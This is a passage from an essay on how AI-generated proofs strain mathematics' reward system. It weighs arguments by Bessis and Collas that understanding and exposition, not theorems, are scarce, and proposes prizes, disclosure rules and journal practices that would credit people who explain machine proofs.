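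The cap protects moderators more than readers. It would not have slowed OpenAI, which put its papers in its own online repository. The cap also treats a minor new theorem the same as a careful explanation of an old one. A mathematician with two theorems and one set of explanatory notes ready in the same month has to hold one back, probably the notes.

One response is to accept that most machine proofs will go unread. Eduardo Sontag, in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, imagines a vast, uneven and repetitive supply of theorems that people search through for what they need. They would choose the direction and judge which results matter. This seems realistic, since mathematicians already ignore most of the literature outside their own speciality. But somebody has to study a proof to discover that it contains a valuable method, and the theorem's statement often gives no hint of one.

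The opposite response is to employ more people to read proofs. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes how an AI system solved one of his open problems, and suggests that academia may have to grow to keep up. He could have found the proof himself, but only because he had spent years proving related results. He wonders whether he would have done that work if he could have pressed a button and waited an hour instead. If young mathematicians skip that training, fewer people will be able to read machine proofs just as the number of proofs increases.

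### Theorems as a stand-in for understanding

Bessis blames the shortage of willing readers on an unwritten honour code. Under this code, the best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems, mathematicians get no credit for definitions, and writing explanations can damage a career. G. H. Hardy expressed this attitude in his memoir when he called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

Bessis uses his own career as evidence. He is best known for proving a classical conjecture about spaces associated with certain groups of symmetries. He is prouder of two definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal, and one of them supplied the crucial ingredient for that proof. After leaving academia, he announced another theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk. He never wrote down the proof, hoping that some young mathematician would, but he later realised that by claiming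 the result he had removed anyone's incentive to do so.

He thinks the code survived because it worked. Proving a major conjecture was so hard that anyone who managed it had almost certainly invented new concepts. Committees could therefore reward the theorem, which they could check, and assume that understanding came with it. The Clay Institute made the same assumption when it offered money for solutions.

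AI has partly broken this connection. A committee can no longer assume that a person who has a theorem also has the idea behind it, although the proof about primitive sets did contain an idea that experts found new and useful.

Bessis also expects many machine results to come from unnoticed connections within the existing literature. A mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions, while a model can train on nearly all of them. He once discovered that one of his own best ideas was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of algebra, and he still considers that discovery the high point of his career. So even if a machine's proof only joins two known ideas, a person can learn a great deal by working out why they fit together.

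### Is a theorem only the residue of the work?

Collas takes a stronger position than Bessis. In his view, the product of mathematics is human understanding, and theorems, proofs and counterexamples are its residue. Universities and funders have always paid for these results because they can count them. Now that machines can mass-produce them, their price is falling towards zero, and it is clear that understanding is what is scarce.

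Collas's main example is a set of ten solutions to long-open problems that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Each cost about $2,000 in computing, though he notes that this leaves out failed attempts and the cost of developing the model. The company published full arguments with Lean certificates, but it named nobody whom a reader could write to, invite to a seminar or ask why a proof goes in one direction instead of another.

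Collas argues that checking a proof's correctness now takes less effort than reading it, repairing its presentation, relating it to other work and teaching it. The company gets the publicity, while unpaid researchers do these more demanding tasks. This is what economists call an externality, a burden that one party's activity imposes on others.

Collas writes that a machine's proof adds nothing to what the field understands until somebody works through it, and he is right about who has to do that work. His claim may be true of the reasons behind a theorem, but the theorem itself can be useful at once, so "residue" undersells it. Gholami and Hajiaghayi could build on fast spanning trees within two days. Collas himself grants that people pass understanding to one another through theorems.

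He also says that turning a correct proof into something usable takes years. But Lichtman and Tao produced a clearer proof in only weeks, and Lei and Ren did so in less than three months. It may still take years for a method to reach textbooks and for people outside the speciality to learn it.

### How could mathematicians get credit for explaining?

Prizes for exposition already exist, but they are small. The American Mathematical Society's Steele Prize for Mathematical Exposition pays $5,000, compared with $1 million for a Millennium Prize. Bessis says in a comment on his essay that there are hardly any large prizes or prestigious careers for anything except proving theorems.

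Collas wants funders to support lasting structures instead of single projects or people. These structures are places where mathematicians and AI companies work together, and the communities that maintain libraries such as Mathlib and evaluate the companies' results. He thinks projects and individuals get the money now because they are easy to count. He leaves the design of the structures to others.

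His demands on the companies are more specific. He wants anyone who announces a result to say whether the full argument is public, who chose the problem and its wording, and who checked the proof independently. They should also name a person who will answer questions and state the terms on which others can build on the work. A journal could adopt these demands now. They would not guarantee a good explanation, but a reader who got stuck would at least know whom to ask.

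Journals could also judge the explanation separately from the proof, as First Proof's referees do. Now that Lean can check correctness, referees have more time to ask whether a specialist could use the method after reading the paper. If not, the journal could publish the theorem as a short notice and save full publication for a readable account, whoever writes it. Hiring committees could then count these accounts as well as new theorems.

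Companies could easily pay people to explain a machine's proof. OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem. The same money would pay dozens of mathematicians $100,000 each to spend a year explaining the proof. Prize sponsors could split the money, for example by awarding $700,000 for the answer and, a few years later, $300,000 for the work that most helped other people use it. The Clay Institute similarly supported the people who explained Perelman's proof, but it had not promised them anything in advance.

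### Can't the models write the explanations?

If AI can write good explanations, there may be no need to pay people for them. Web Directions' *Grant Sanderson*, a summary of an interview with a maker of popular mathematics videos, raises the possibility that AI will become good at explaining as well as proving. The mathematician Matt Baker (2026) already calls AI "an amazing writing tool" in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*.

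*Online Transportation via Shifted Geometric Scales* (November 2026) includes a checklist of what AI contributed. The researchers chose the question, and ChatGPT helped with everything else. It contributed the novel idea of minimising a second quantity together with the one they were already using, and it wrote the entire first draft. The researchers then reorganised the draft, with more help from ChatGPT, to make it more intuitive.

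The main results of *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) also came from AI systems. The author then asked for simpler proofs, and Claude Opus found the one that the paper uses for one of its two main bounds. So models can help simplify proofs, an important part of digesting them, when somebody asks them to.

In both cases a person decided when the argument was clear enough. People also need to know whether an explanation is true, because a fluent one can be false. skybrian, a blog that collects links, quotes a mathematician formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. He gave Claude Fable and ChatGPT some classic papers and had them write an account of the theory he needed. The next day, a company's formal-proof tool found a counterexample to one of their claims. Similarly, Codex checked the paper on copying, and three of its four full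 audits found errors for the author to correct. Formal tools can therefore make machine explanations safer, although no tool can check whether an explanation helps anyone.

A machine explanation can also be too long for anybody to read, like the 250,000 pages on the Riemann hypothesis. Better models will probably write shorter ones. Even then, as Collas argues, each reader has to rebuild the understanding in their own mind. This will always take some time, though a good explanation might cut it from a year to a month.

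This is a good reason to change what an exposition prize pays for. If models can produce explanations by the thousand, paying for the text would only create another flood of explanations. A sponsor should pay for helping people understand a proof, even if the winner used ChatGPT to do it.

### Who decides which explanation is good?

The other objection is that judging exposition is subjective. Groups of mathematicians agreed closely about which of nine simple proofs explained the most, but nobody has shown that they would agree about a hundred pages on fluid flow. Bessis admits that rewarding theorems has helped to protect mathematics from favouritism. A committee would find it hard to ignore an unknown mathematician who had correctly proved a famous conjecture, but it could favour its friends by calling an outsider's explanation unenlightening.

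Replacing judgement with a count would create other problems. Collas cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If universities rewarded pages of exposition, they would get more pages, and if they rewarded downloads, people would write about whatever was already popular. Testing what readers can do after reading, as Avigad's account suggests, would be better, but it takes time and someone still has to choose the test problems.

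These difficulties are a reason to keep rewarding theorems and to add credit for exposition, without making one large prize depend on a jury's taste. With a million dollars, a sponsor could give 20 awards of $50,000 for explanations of different proofs, each chosen by a different panel a few years after the proof appeared. Some panels would choose badly, but each mistake would misdirect only $50,000.
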